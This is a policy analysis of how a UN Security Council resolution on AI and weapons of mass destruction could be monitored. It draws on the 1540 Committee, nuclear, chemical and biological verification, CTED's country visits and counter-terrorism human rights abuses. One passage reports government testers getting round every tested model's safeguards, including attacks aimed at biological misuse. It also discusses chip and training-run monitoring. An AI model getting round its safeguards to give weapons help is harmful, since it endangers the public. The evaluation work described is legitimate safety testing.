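Suppose a government reports a decree requiring its laboratories to keep an inventory of dangerous pathogens. The experts can read the decree, but they cannot count the vials, interview laboratory staff or send a test parcel through customs. If a newspaper reported that vials were missing, the experts could not raise it with the government on their own initiative.

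The Committee does not declare states in breach either, and Resolution 1540 provides no penalty for a state whose matrix is mostly blank. The Council could still take up a serious case under Chapter VII, but any permanent member could veto action against that state.

Governments wanted supervision without verification, mainly to protect their sovereignty, as India and Pakistan made clear in 2004 and Russia has since. Discretion also makes practical sense, because a detailed account of how badly a country guards its pathogens would help thieves.

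Defenders of the design say that cooperation gets more states to take part. A small foreign ministry will more readily invite a visitor who offers help than one who looks for faults. In late 2014 the Committee's chair told the UN Security Council that a visit to Malawi had led directly to that country's first report, and that the Committee had engaged with 18 of the 21 states that had not yet reported. Most of the 21 have since reported, and by August 2025, 11 states had asked the Committee for direct help writing a report or an action plan.

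This is good evidence that cooperation produces reports, but it is little evidence that pathogens are any safer. A less gentle approach can produce reports too, since every UN member sent one under Resolution 1373, which came with far more political pressure. Some export control officials want more information than the matrices can provide. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, according to UNODA, they repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists alone no longer show whether a system is effective, and that practice matters equally.

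States can also have both help and inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the nuclear and chemical inspectorates offer their members both.

### Weapons treaties with and without inspectors

Nuclear safeguards are the most developed system of checks. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure it, compare it with the records, and install seals and cameras. The agency spends well over €100 million a year on this. Its board can refer a state to the Security Council if it thinks the state has broken the rules. The system can miss things. As Wasil and colleagues recount, an Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. But inspectors could then investigate on site and turn the group's accusation into an official finding.

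The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely inspects chemical plants and can investigate alleged violations. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to comply with inspections. The other members eventually suspended some of its rights. The penalty was mild, but they could base it on the findings of investigations.

The **Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention** has no inspectors. Its parties exchange voluntary annual reports. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, 74 of the 113 parties that submitted a report in the latest count kept it from the public. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party, and the world learned of it from defectors. Governments negotiated a verification protocol for years, but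 the United States refused to support it in 2001, partly to protect companies' proprietary information.

Resolution 1540 can work with light supervision partly because the nuclear and chemical inspectorates already check many of the materials it covers. Biology has no equivalent inspectorate, and an AI resolution would not have one to rely on either.

### The American proposal for AI-assisted verification

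President Trump's September 2025 proposal to enforce the biological convention with an AI verification system was therefore aimed at the weakest of the three treaties. Russia called the idea "brilliant". But *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) found no further American action by early December. That month the convention's working group ended its session with only draft reports, which recommended a new group on compliance and verification. The parties scheduled four meetings for 2026. By then the proposal had changed the tone of a debate stalled since 2001, but it had produced neither a verification system nor a public description of one.

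The most plausible use of software is to compare what states declare with what others can see. It could read budgets, patents, procurement notices and scientific papers in many languages, and flag, for example, a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. An analyst would then decide whether to ask the government about it. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a similar one-year voluntary pilot.

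The software would have the most data on countries that publish the most, so it might prompt more questions about open societies than about closed ones. It also could not solve the problem that the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons. According to Fluegel, some specialists think this makes true verification of the convention impossible. A similar tool could be useful to the 1540 Committee, because comparing 193 states' laws with their published licences and court cases is too much work for nine experts. The Committee's members would first have to let the experts use information that states had not offered.

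### What checking an AI resolution would take

Early work on AI verification mostly listed possible methods. Wasil and colleagues studied older security agreements and left methods for AI to future research. A second paper from 2024, by several of the same people, described ten methods. Some work from a distance, such as satellite imaging; some need the suspected state's permission; and others rely on features built into chips.

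In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues published a more technical study of how states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. They found six largely independent approaches, three based on chips or devices attached to them and three based on people, including whistleblowers. They warned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

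A resolution on WMD raises five separate questions, and most of them have little to do with chips.

| What to check | Method | Who must give access | State of the method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a law exists | Document review | Nobody, if the law is public | Routine |
| Whether developers test | Independent evaluation before release | The developer, and in practice its government | In use, mostly by consent; the European Commission can also demand access |
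| Whether safeguards hold | Repeated attempts to get round them | Often nobody beyond the developer's ordinary sign-up | In use, but results soon go out of date |
| Whether weights are secure | Security audit and simulated attack | The developer, its cloud provider and usually its government | Common for ordinary computer systems; no agreed international standard for weights |
| Whether developers declare large training runs | Chip and data-centre monitoring | Data-centre owners, chip makers and the host state | Declarations exist in EU law; most monitoring is experimental |

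The 1540 Committee could review AI laws with its present methods and a few more specialists. It could also ask each government how many developers its regulator had examined and how many releases the regulator had stopped. The Committee would have to rely on the government's own answers, but a regulator that had never examined a developer would find that awkward to admit.

**Testing.** Documents can show that a developer ran a test, but someone else has to repeat it to check the result, preferably on a version of the model without safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested leading models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

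None of this gives a UN committee access, and the United States and China would both refuse to grant it. It would be more realistic for one country's institute to repeat a sample of another's tests, but each side would worry about exposing its models and its test questions. Researchers are working on secure hardware that would run a secret test on a secret model and release only the score. But governments would have to trust the hardware, which may come from the country they are checking.

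A tester can often check an AI system's safeguards without special permission, by signing up as a customer and trying to obtain forbidden help. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. One kind of attack, aimed at biological misuse, took experts minutes on one model and several hours on another released six months later.

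Foreign governments can test open-weight models even more easily. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and it did not need China's consent because anyone could download the weights. Test results for a closed model can quickly become outdated, because the company can change its filters the next day. Testing a model as a customer also does not show whether the company investigates suspicious users. China is unlikely to accept an American agency's findings about Chinese companies, or the United States a Chinese agency's findings about American ones, so even a good test may not settle a dispute between them.

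An auditor can check who has access to a model's weights, whether the company encrypts them and whether hired attackers can reach them. This requires deep access to the company's systems and would produce a list of weaknesses useful to a thief, so an international body could expect at most a certificate from a national auditor, without the findings. Even a clean audit covers only the company's security on the day of the test. Nuclear inspectors can notice missing material, but someone who copies a model leaves the original in place, and the owner may never find out.

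**Training runs.** The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's computing threshold. Detecting developers who fail to notify is harder. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that can show where its chips are. This would help against smuggling, but it wouldn't show what the chips are computing either. The draft treaty on artificial superintelligence would go much further by gathering advanced chips in declared, monitored facilities.

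Monitoring on this scale would miss many of the training runs that matter for biological weapons, because those runs can be much smaller. The 2023 American order set its threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, could reach that in a month at 40% of their top speed, and many universities and small companies can afford to rent that many. Reaching the EU's general threshold of 10^25 operations in a month would take 10,000 of the same chips, which is closer to the size of operation that Baker and colleagues had in mind.

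### Which duties to make binding anyway

A duty that nobody can check is still worth having if it does some good each time a state obeys it and other governments do not relax their own precautions on the assumption that everyone has obeyed.

Criminal laws meet both conditions. Anyone can check whether a state has passed one, prosecutors can use it without help from the UN, and no government would stop watching for terrorists because a neighbouring state had passed one. A ban on state support is nearly impossible to verify, but it places no burden on honest governments. If a defector or a leaked document exposed a violation, the state could not claim that its conduct was lawful. This was one benefit of the Biological Weapons Convention when the Soviet programme came to light.

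A duty to report serious attempts at misuse also belongs in this group. Some companies and governments would not report incidents, but each honest report could still warn others about a method or a customer.

DNA screening is easier to check than any of the duties on AI developers, because a regulator can place a test order. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this and reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Their test showed that a few people with a modest budget can find out whether screening works. An AI resolution could require governments to run such tests each year and publish the pass rate.

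Whether a duty to secure model weights can work without verification is harder to judge. Governments and developers already want to protect valuable models from theft, so a binding duty would require most of them to do something they favour. The danger arises when a company stores its weights abroad and relies on the host state's report that the data centres there are secure. The company should demand its own audit in the rental contract, and the resolution could require it to do so. An auditor could then inspect the data centre without the host state having to admit UN inspectors.

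Testing to a common standard would give false assurance if only developers and their governments saw the evidence. A developer could choose an easy test, its government could report that the model had passed, and the 1540 Committee could enter an "X", which would confirm only that a testing law existed. Regulators elsewhere might then admit the model without looking further. If the Council cannot agree on outside evaluation, it should require developers to publish their methods and a summary of the results, so that other experts could at least criticise them. It should also forbid anyone to present the Committee's entry as approval of a model.

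Declarations of large training runs would be the least useful without checks. Developers with something to hide would not declare their projects, so the list would cover only those of honest developers, but other states might take it as complete. The Council would do better to leave this requirement out until the states that host the largest data centres agree to have those centres monitored.

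## The Counter-Terrorism Committee as an institutional model

The Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC), which monitors how states carry out Resolution 1373, looks further into states' conduct than the 1540 Committee does, though it is not an inspectorate. Its expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), visits countries and assesses how their counter-terrorism laws work in practice. The CTC has also advised governments on new technology for several years without asking the Council for new legal duties.

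### From written reports to visits

The Council created the CTC in Resolution 1373, with all fifteen Council members on it and no end date. Its first chairman, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, assured governments that it would not act as a tribunal. The committee began by asking whether a state had the necessary laws, especially on terrorist financing. It then asked whether police, customs and other agencies could enforce those laws, and finally how well the state worked with others to bring terrorists to justice. A small team of hired experts read each national report and drafted a letter with further questions, which the state answered in another report.

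Every UN member sent a first report, but the CTC tended to respond to each report with another letter. By about 2006 it had received more than 600 reports, and some governments had written four or five. Often the same few officials also had to report to the Council's Al-Qaida sanctions committee and, from 2004, to the 1540 Committee. Replies came in later and later, and diplomats began to speak of "reporting fatigue". The CTC also learned less from the later reports than from the first ones. A government could quote its law on border checks, but the CTC could not tell from the report whether officials carried out those checks.

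The Council responded on 26 March 2004 with Resolution 1535, which created CTED and let it visit states that consented. CTED made its first visit, to Morocco, in March 2005, but the Council did not declare it operational until that December, 21 months after creating it. An AI resolution that created its own expert staff might face a similar delay.

From 2006, CTED wrote the assessments itself and asked governments to correct them. This change moved much of the paperwork from overstretched ministries to the UN and is probably the most useful lesson from the CTC's early years.

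### The mandate as last renewed

The CTC is permanent, but CTED needs regular renewal. In 2021 the Council extended it for four years, to the end of 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Renews Mandate of Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate for 4 Years*. The current term comes from Resolution 2810, which the Council adopted unanimously on 29 December 2025 and which runs until 5 January 2029. (The headline of the United Nations' *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2025) gives the extension as one year, but the text below it has the right date.)

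The Council left CTED's tasks and priorities unchanged, and its members disagreed only about how long to extend its mandate. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025), the United States, which drafts the Council's texts on terrorism, wanted the mandate to end in March 2028, while the other fourteen members wanted the usual four years. Thirteen of them formally objected to the American draft, Pakistan later backed them, and the two sides settled on about three years. The negotiation took less than a month. A Council that can renew an expert body this easily might accept a similar one for AI, but creating a body is much harder than renewing one, and the United States, which wanted the shortest term, also has the most AI companies.

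### One assessment, step by step

CTED staff first fill in a detailed survey of a state's laws and institutions, using official and public information, and send it to the government for corrections. The CTC then agrees on a list of countries to visit. Because it works by consensus, any of its fifteen members can hold up the list, and each country must also agree to be visited.

A visit usually lasts several days. CTED brings specialists from other organisations, such as the police body Interpol or the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), and the team meets ministers' staff, prosecutors, police and financial investigators. The team may also go to an airport or border crossing. Afterwards CTED drafts a report with recommendations, the government comments on it, and the CTC approves it.

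CTED does not pay for the improvements it recommends. It tells UNODC, other UN bodies and donor governments what the country needs, and one of them has to offer the money or the trainers. Years later, CTED may return to see what has changed.

This seems to have worked in Côte d'Ivoire. CTED told the Council in August 2025 that the country had secured its first convictions for terrorist financing after a coordination committee brought together its financial intelligence unit, investigators and judicial authorities. UNODC had provided training and other support. A conviction is much better evidence than a new statute, since it means officials have used the law. But this is CTED's own account, and Côte d'Ivoire has suffered jihadist attacks, so its government had strong reasons of its own to act.

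By the early 2020s CTED had made more than 150 visits to over 100 states, and at its recent pace it should have made around 200 visits by now. In August 2025 its executive director, Natalia Gherman, reported visits over the previous six months to Cameroon, Chad, Hungary, Malta, Norway and Somalia, according to the United Nations' *Joint Briefing to the Security Council on the 21st Report*. A year later, the Secretary-General's half-yearly report on the Islamic State group covered follow-up visits to Italy, Jamaica, Japan, Tajikistan and Togo (Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026)). At ten to twelve visits a year, CTED would need 16 to 19 years to visit every UN member once.

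### What stays confidential

The CTC published most of the national reports of its early years, in which governments described their own efforts. It keeps experts' reports on their later visits confidential unless the country agrees to release them, which few have done. CTED publishes global surveys, which describe progress region by region and seldom single out a country's failings.

Confidentiality makes governments more willing to let the experts in, and it keeps terrorists from learning which airport has the weakest checks. It also makes CTED's results hard to judge. There is no public figure for the share of its recommendations that states have carried out, so outsiders cannot tell whether Côte d'Ivoire is typical. They also cannot easily check whether a government used a recommendation to tighten its laws against terrorists or against its critics.

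### Advice on drones, payments and the internet

The CTC met in Mumbai and New Delhi on 28 and 29 October 2022 to discuss terrorists' use of new technology. It adopted the Delhi Declaration, which covered the internet and social media, new payment and fundraising methods, and drones. The members announced that they would draw up non-binding guiding principles with CTED's help. That December the Council welcomed the declaration in a statement reported in ThePrint's *Under India's presidency, UNSC adopts statement underscoring obligation of nations*.

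The CTC adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on drones in December 2023 and principles on financial technology, named after Algeria, in January 2025. In 2025 its members were still negotiating the principles on terrorists' use of the internet. These have probably taken longer because advice on removing terrorist material from the internet quickly leads to arguments about censorship, while few governments object to advice on keeping armed drones away from airports.

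The advice has some influence after the CTC adopts it. On the five follow-up visits reported in 2026, CTED found that the use of drones as weapons was a worldwide concern, and it could refer governments to the Abu Dhabi principles. A state that ignores the principles breaks no law, but it may have to explain why to visiting experts. The 1540 Committee's voluntary guide on export controls has no comparable programme of assessment visits to support it.

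The CTC had used this method before. In 2015 it drew up the Madrid Guiding Principles on foreign terrorist fighters, and in 2018, when many fighters were leaving Syria and Iraq, it adopted additions to them. The Council had asked it to review the principles, but it did not need a Council resolution to adopt the additions.

### What the Council adopted on 11 September 2026

The Council returned to terrorists' use of technology on the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, at a meeting France called. AI came up repeatedly. According to Channel Africa's *Terrorists turn global innovations into weapons, UN warns*, members called for responsible governance of AI and closer partnerships with technology companies.

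Press accounts differ on what the Council adopted. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) describes a presidential statement, a formal text that the Council's president issues on behalf of all fifteen members. In Xinhua's summary, which does not mention AI, the Council expressed deep concern about the growing use of new technologies for terrorism, particularly the internet and drones, and noted that new technology can also help fight terrorism. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*, a report from the Indian agency IANS, instead describes a press statement, a less formal text meant for the media. It quotes a sentence that lists AI among the technologies the Council must counter.

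It was almost certainly a presidential statement. Global Issues carried a UN notice that day saying members were about to adopt one, and Channel Africa also reported one. The sentence IANS quotes is about what the Council "must" do, and it sounds more like a speaker's remark than language agreed by fifteen governments. The statement may mention AI, but none of these accounts reports an instruction to states about AI models, a finding that AI threatens the peace, or any reference to AI and WMD.

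Channel Africa and the UN notice wrongly called it the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The Council adopted one in December 2022, when it welcomed the Delhi Declaration, and another, unanimously, in January 2025, according to the United Nations. Agreeing on general statements against terrorism is therefore less of an achievement than the anniversary coverage suggested.

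### CTED and the 1540 Committee's experts

The two bodies do similar work for committees with the same fifteen members, but they differ greatly in size and in what their staff may do.

| | CTED | Group of Experts of the 1540 Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 50 posts in recent years | Nine posts, six of them filled in March 2026, plus a few support staff |
| Budget in 2025 | Nearly four times as large | About $3.5 million |
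| Head | An executive director with the rank of assistant secretary-general | A coordinator chosen from the experts |
| Visits | Five or six in each half-year reported | A few a year, by invitation |
| Purpose of visits | To assess the state and recommend changes | To discuss implementation and offer help |
| What the public sees | Global surveys and guides; few country reports | Tables of each state's laws, if the state agrees |
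| End of mandate | 5 January 2029 | 30 November 2032 |

CTED's independence is limited because the CTC sets its policy, approves its visits and can change its reports. But CTED's staff are UN employees, whom the Charter forbids to take instructions from any government, and they have a senior director who can speak to ministers and to the Council. The 1540 Committee's experts have no such director, and a single Committee member can block their proposals.

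In early August 2026, the Counter-Terrorism Committee and the 1540 Committee both lacked chairs because Council members still had not agreed on who would lead their committees that year. The Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED) had nevertheless kept visiting countries. A standing staff can keep working through this kind of deadlock, at least on tasks that members have already approved.

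### What an AI resolution could copy

A **standing technical staff** is the most valuable part of the model. If the 1540 Committee supervised an AI resolution, it would not need a staff as large as CTED's. Ten specialists in model testing, computer security and DNA screening could read national laws critically and notice when a regulator described a test that would find nothing. At CTED's average cost of roughly $250,000 per post, they would cost about $2.5 million a year, which is over 70% of the 1540 Committee's support budget for 2025.

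National AI institutes could lend staff instead, which would be cheaper and faster. But only a few countries have such institutes, so the experts would come mainly from rich states and their allies. Other governments would reasonably ask whether these experts were working for the UN or for their own governments. Paying some experts from the UN's budget and recruiting in Africa, Asia and Latin America would be worth the extra expense.

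Visits would suit countries that have laws to enforce but no leading AI developers. In a country with several large data centres and a company that makes DNA to order, a visiting team could ask the regulator how many data centres it had examined, ask prosecutors how they would charge someone who sold a modified model, and watch officials place a test order with the DNA company. None of this requires access to a frontier model. The Committee would learn far more than it could from reading the country's laws, and the host government would get advice it could use.

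An AI team could also focus its visits on fewer countries than a counter-terrorism team can. Terrorists may attack or raise money almost anywhere, so CTED has reason to visit nearly every country. If about ten states are home to the leading developers, a team working at CTED's pace could visit all of them in a year and then move on to the main hosting countries.

Guidance that can change without a Council vote would help with details that go out of date, such as how to test a model or which attacks a company should expect on its weights. Agreeing on it would be slow if the Committee followed the CTC's procedure. The drone principles took about 14 months from the Delhi meeting, and the financial principles took about 26 months. All fifteen members had to agree, so even the elected members in effect had a veto.

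It would be better for the Committee to agree on short principles, such as that developers should test a model without its safeguards, and let the technical staff publish and update the methods. Members would have 30 days to object to an update, and several would have to object to block it. Russia, which wants the 1540 experts under strict direction, would probably resist even this. But the advice would not be binding, so a member that disliked it could decline to follow it.

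### What would not carry over

CTED can learn most of what it needs from governments. Banks hold the records of suspicious payments, but states have long licensed banks and have financial investigators who can demand those records. In AI, the people who know most about a model's dangerous capabilities usually work for the company that built it. A team visiting Washington could learn little from federal officials about an unreleased model. Most countries have no testing institute, and their officials might know no more than the visiting team.

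CTED already works with technology companies on terrorist material online, but the companies take part voluntarily. That may be enough for propaganda, because anyone can check on a public website whether a company has removed it, but outsiders cannot see a developer's unreleased tests. An AI visit to a frontier developer's home country would be useful only if national law let the regulator see the tests and bring the visitors along. The United States and China would both refuse to allow that today.

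Confidentiality is the harder obstacle. CTED can promise a country that the public will not see its report, but all fifteen Council members will. A government may accept this for a report on passport checks, but it would not accept it for one describing how to get weapons advice from its most advanced model, because its rivals would be among the readers. CTED's experts could examine the evidence in the host country, leave it there, and tell the Committee only whether the developer's tests were adequate. The Committee would then have to rely on their judgment without seeing the evidence, and its members have so far been reluctant to trust them even with much smaller responsibilities.

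CTED has also worked mostly on dangers other than AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. The Secretary-General's report of July 2026 found that AI had become a recurring feature of terrorist activity, citing its use in choosing targets, detecting surveillance and evading the police. Specialists in these subjects would not necessarily know whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen. The 1540 Committee's experts are closer to that question, which is a reason to have them adopt CTED's methods rather than assign the subject to CTED.

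Political support for the UN's counter-terrorism work is also weakening. In July 2026 the General Assembly reviewed its counter-terrorism strategy and, for the first time in twenty years, failed to reach consensus. It adopted the text by 140 votes to three, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. The Assembly's strategy is separate from the CTC, and the United States had voted to renew CTED only six months earlier. But a larger expert staff for AI would need American support for its mandate, and probably American money.

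## Human rights abuses under Council counter-terrorism mandates

In Resolution 1373 the Security Council ordered every state to punish terrorism but did not define it. Governments wrote their own definitions, and many have since used them against journalists, protesters and opposition parties. Resolution 1540 has attracted far fewer complaints of this kind, probably because few people own centrifuges or dangerous pathogens. Far more people use AI models, so an AI resolution would be closer to Resolution 1373 in this respect.

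### An offence without a definition

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* requires states to treat terrorist acts as "serious criminal offences" but doesn't specify which acts it covers. The Council drew on the 1999 convention on terrorist financing, whose definition covers acts meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's independent expert (special rapporteur) on human rights and counter-terrorism, points out in her 2018 report to the General Assembly that the Council chose not to adopt this definition explicitly.

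Governments have argued for decades over whether a definition of terrorism should exempt armed struggle against occupation, so agreeing on one would probably have taken longer than the seventeen days between the September 11 attacks and the adoption of Resolution 1373. According to UN Press, El Salvador, speaking for the Latin American and Caribbean states at the General Assembly's 2018 session, called the lack of a definition an unjustifiable legal gap that harms human rights and due process. Resolution 1373 mentions human rights standards only in a non-binding paragraph on screening asylum seekers.

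A ministry that has to write a terrorism offence can define it to include property damage or disruption of public services, which covers many strikes and protests. Once a group fits the definition, the government can also freeze its bank accounts, watch its members and stop them from travelling. ACHRS's *Defining Terrorism to Respect and Protect Human Rights* (2026), a human rights group's account of a recent UN report, describes a "cascade of violations" that starts with criminal offences and extends to police powers, blacklists and immigration law. Ní Aoláin considers national blacklists more harmful to rights than the Council's own list, because a state can add a name without any other state's agreement.

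The government can then answer its critics by saying that the UN requires the law. Ní Aoláin feared that states would use the Council's resolutions as a shield for widespread violations. She also found that governments often rush such laws through parliament, and that some cite international obligations to get around constitutional limits. In 2009 Navanethem Pillay, then the UN's human rights commissioner, told the CTC that Resolution 1373 had had "a very serious negative impact on human rights".

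### What the studies measured

The broadest survey, Human Rights Watch's *In the Name of Security* (2012), found that at least 51 countries had counter-terrorism laws before the September 11 attacks and that more than 140 had passed or revised such laws since. It examined the laws of 130 countries for eight features that threaten rights, including broad definitions of terrorism, bans on organisations, detention without charge and special courts. Most of the definitions were broad and open-ended.

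This is good evidence about what the laws allow but weaker evidence about how often governments abuse them, because Human Rights Watch chose its cases to illustrate dangers and did not count prosecutions.

Ní Aoláin's 2018 report is a legal analysis of the Council's resolutions since 2001, so it also does not measure how common abuse is. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council holds interactive dialogue* (2019), 66% of the relevant communications handled under her mandate since it began in 2005 concerned security measures used against civil society. For the last two years, the figure was 68%. These percentages cover only complaints that reached the rapporteurs and that they took up, so they do not show what share of all terrorism cases are abusive. In a longer 2019 report, Ní Aoláin linked the worldwide shrinking of space for civil society since 2001 "indisputably" to the expansion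 of security measures, but the complaint figures cannot prove that link.

Her mandate's 2023 global study drew on a wider range of sources. Amnesty International's *Special Rapporteur on the promotion and protection of human rights* lists 13 regional consultations, two surveys and 110 written submissions, 78 of them from civil society. People who had suffered abuse were the most likely to respond, so the study is more reliable on what kinds of abuse occur and where than on how often they occur.

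In March 2026, the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies told the UN Human Rights Council that successive rapporteurs had for two decades named vague definitions of terrorism among the most common causes of abuse (*Vague definitions of terrorism used to suppress peaceful opposition and undermine rights*).

### Three national laws

Swaziland, now called Eswatini, passed a Suppression of Terrorism Act in 2008. That November the government used it to ban the leading opposition party, the People's United Democratic Movement, and arrested the party's president, Mario Masuku. He spent about ten months in custody before a court acquitted him. Human Rights Watch records that the justice minister defended the law as "part of the UN conventions" that the country had ratified. Security Council Resolution 1373 is not a convention and does not require any state to ban a party.

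Ethiopia's 2009 anti-terrorism law listed enforcing agreements made under the UN and the African Union as one of its aims. In January 2012 a federal court convicted three journalists and two opposition politicians of terrorism offences. Human Rights Watch reported that the evidence was mainly online articles critical of the government and telephone conversations about peaceful protest, and that the authorities had denied the defendants lawyers for three months. Ethiopia replaced the law in 2020.

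Tunisia passed its present law in 2015, after gunmen killed dozens of people at a museum and a beach resort. In April 2025 a court sentenced opposition politicians and others to as much as 66 years in prison on charges that included terrorism. Fuhrer (2026), in *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights*, reports that a campaign group raised Tunisia's use of the law against political opponents at the Human Rights Council in March 2026. (The article dates the law to 2025, apparently by mistake.)

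### Foreign fighters, passenger data and biometrics

The Council went further in Resolution 2178 of September 2014, when thousands of people were travelling to join the Islamic State group in Syria and Iraq. It required states to make it a crime to travel abroad, or try to, for terrorist acts or training. Travelling abroad is ordinarily legal, so the offence depends on whether the traveller's purpose is terrorist, and the Council still had not defined terrorism. According to Ní Aoláin, the travel offence did not come from a negotiated treaty, unlike the duties on terrorist financing, and the Council adopted the text without prior discussion.

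Resolution 2396 of December 2017 requires states to collect passenger details from airlines in advance and develop the ability to analyse booking records. They must also keep watch lists of known and suspected terrorists and build systems to collect biometric data, which may include fingerprints and facial recognition. In 2014 the Council had only called on states to obtain advance passenger details. Resolution 2396 made this a duty, which suggests that a recommendation in an AI resolution might later become binding.

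The Council required states to follow human rights law when they used these systems, but it did not specify how to protect the rights affected. In Just Security's *The U.N. Security Council's Outsized Role in Shaping Counter Terrorism Regulation*, Ní Aoláin calls such general references to human rights law "hollow and artificial". She argues that if the Council can describe a passenger database in detail, it can describe the safeguards just as fully.

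### Abuses the Council caused and abuses it excused

The Council bears the most responsibility for abuses of a power that the state would not have had without its resolution. Resolution 2396 is the clearest case. If a government with no data protection law built a database of travellers' faces because of that resolution, it was doing what the Council had ordered. The resolution had less effect in the United States and the European Union, which already had their own passenger data rules.

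The mandate probably contributed less in Swaziland and Ethiopia. Swaziland's king had banned all political parties by decree in 1973, and Ethiopia had tried journalists and opposition leaders for treason after a disputed election in 2005. Both governments had suppressed opponents without a terrorism law. Their terrorism laws added a new offence and a justification that foreign governments found harder to reject.

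In other cases the mandate merely provided an excuse, or played no part. Human Rights Watch cites British police searches of more than half a million people without reasonable suspicion between 2007 and 2011. Its summary says the police relied on laws passed after the September 11 attacks, but Parliament had created the search power in 2000. Egypt's emergency law dated from 1981. Russia relabelled an existing war in Chechnya as a fight against international terrorism. Some governments tortured suspects without citing any law.

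The survey cannot show how many of the 140 countries would have passed terrorism laws without the Council's resolutions. Human Rights Watch names several motives, including attacks at home, the resolutions and pressure from the United States. None of these studies compares states that had suffered attacks with similar states that faced only the Council's demands, which would help separate these motives. The evidence supports the moderate conclusion that the Council caused many governments to pass terrorism laws sooner or make them broader, but that governments usually decided for themselves to use those laws against critics.

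### What the Council changed

The Council's defenders can cite real improvements. In Resolution 1456 of January 2003, it declared that states must ensure their counter-terrorism measures comply with international law, including human rights law. In 2005, it included a similar requirement in a numbered paragraph of Resolution 1624.

The UN Security Council also supplied a partial definition of terrorism in October 2004, a month after the school siege in Beslan, Russia. *Resolution 1566 (2004)* describes criminal acts that meet all three of the following conditions. The person must intend to cause death or serious injury, or take hostages. The purpose must be to spread terror, intimidate a population or coerce a government or international organisation. The act must also be an offence under an existing terrorism treaty. This description would exclude almost any protest, but no parliament had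 to narrow its law to match, because the paragraph begins with "Recalls" and then only "calls upon" states to prevent and punish such acts. Ní Aoláin found that states appeared to treat the description as a minimum and build broader definitions on it.

Staffing also changed slowly. In 2002 Jeremy Greenstock, the CTC's first chairman, said human rights law was "outside the scope" of its mandate. CTED appointed a human rights adviser in 2005 but did not let them advise the committee itself until 2006. CTED later added more advisers, which Ní Aoláin welcomed. But in 2018 she found that CTED's experts still had limited contact with independent organisations on country visits, and that it did not assess respect for rights in a way that allowed comparison between states.

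Courts have probably done more to curb abuses than the rights clauses have. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled an EU order freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's sanctions list, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The following year the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. In December 2022 it exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions. Neither reform covers the lists that states keep under Resolution 1373. Human Rights Watch also credits court challenges and public pressure where governments repealed or softened counter-terrorism laws. In 2011, for example, Britain cut the time police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge from 28 days to 14.

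A government can also defend itself by citing another body's approval. At the March 2026 debate, Côte d'Ivoire answered concerns about its terrorism law by saying that experts from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against terrorist financing, had helped draft it and confirmed that it complied with international law. FATF specialises in financial crime, so its approval is weak evidence that trials are fair.

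Ben Saul, the rapporteur who prompted that debate, wants a narrow international definition of terrorism. It would cover only hostage-taking and crimes that intentionally cause death or serious injury, and only where the person meant both to spread terror or coerce a government and to advance a political or ideological purpose. It would exempt impartial humanitarian work and protest that does not kill or injure. Several campaign groups replied that better wording would not be enough, because governments built post-2001 security law to avoid due process. Britain offers some support for both views. Saul said at a press conference recorded by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) that the British government had banned the protest group Palestine Action and that British courts had found the ban disproportionate. Britain's fairly well-developed law did not prevent the ban, but it gave the courts a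 standard for judging it.

### How an AI resolution could repeat the pattern

Treaties already define chemical and biological weapons, which would help the drafters of an AI resolution, but phrases such as "material help", "lawful purpose" and "misuse" would be vague. Negotiators might also extend the resolution to more groups. China has already asked for action against extremists as well as terrorists, and the Council has never defined extremism either.

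**Identity checks.** Governments could reasonably require developers to know who is using a model that can help with a pathogen. A government could stretch this into a rule that everyone must show identification to use any chatbot and that companies must store every conversation. People ask chatbots about illness, religion and politics, so the records could reveal far more than a list of airline passengers. China has required providers of AI content tools to verify users' identities since January 2023, so it would not need a resolution to do this, but a resolution would make it harder for others to object. Amnesty International's *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur* summarises the finding that intrusive technologies adopted for exceptional threats, with promises of strict limits, usually spread to general use.

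Automatic reporting to the police would also affect mostly innocent people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are trying to make a weapon. A filter that caught all ten and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of the rest would report about 1,010 people, of whom 99% would be innocent.

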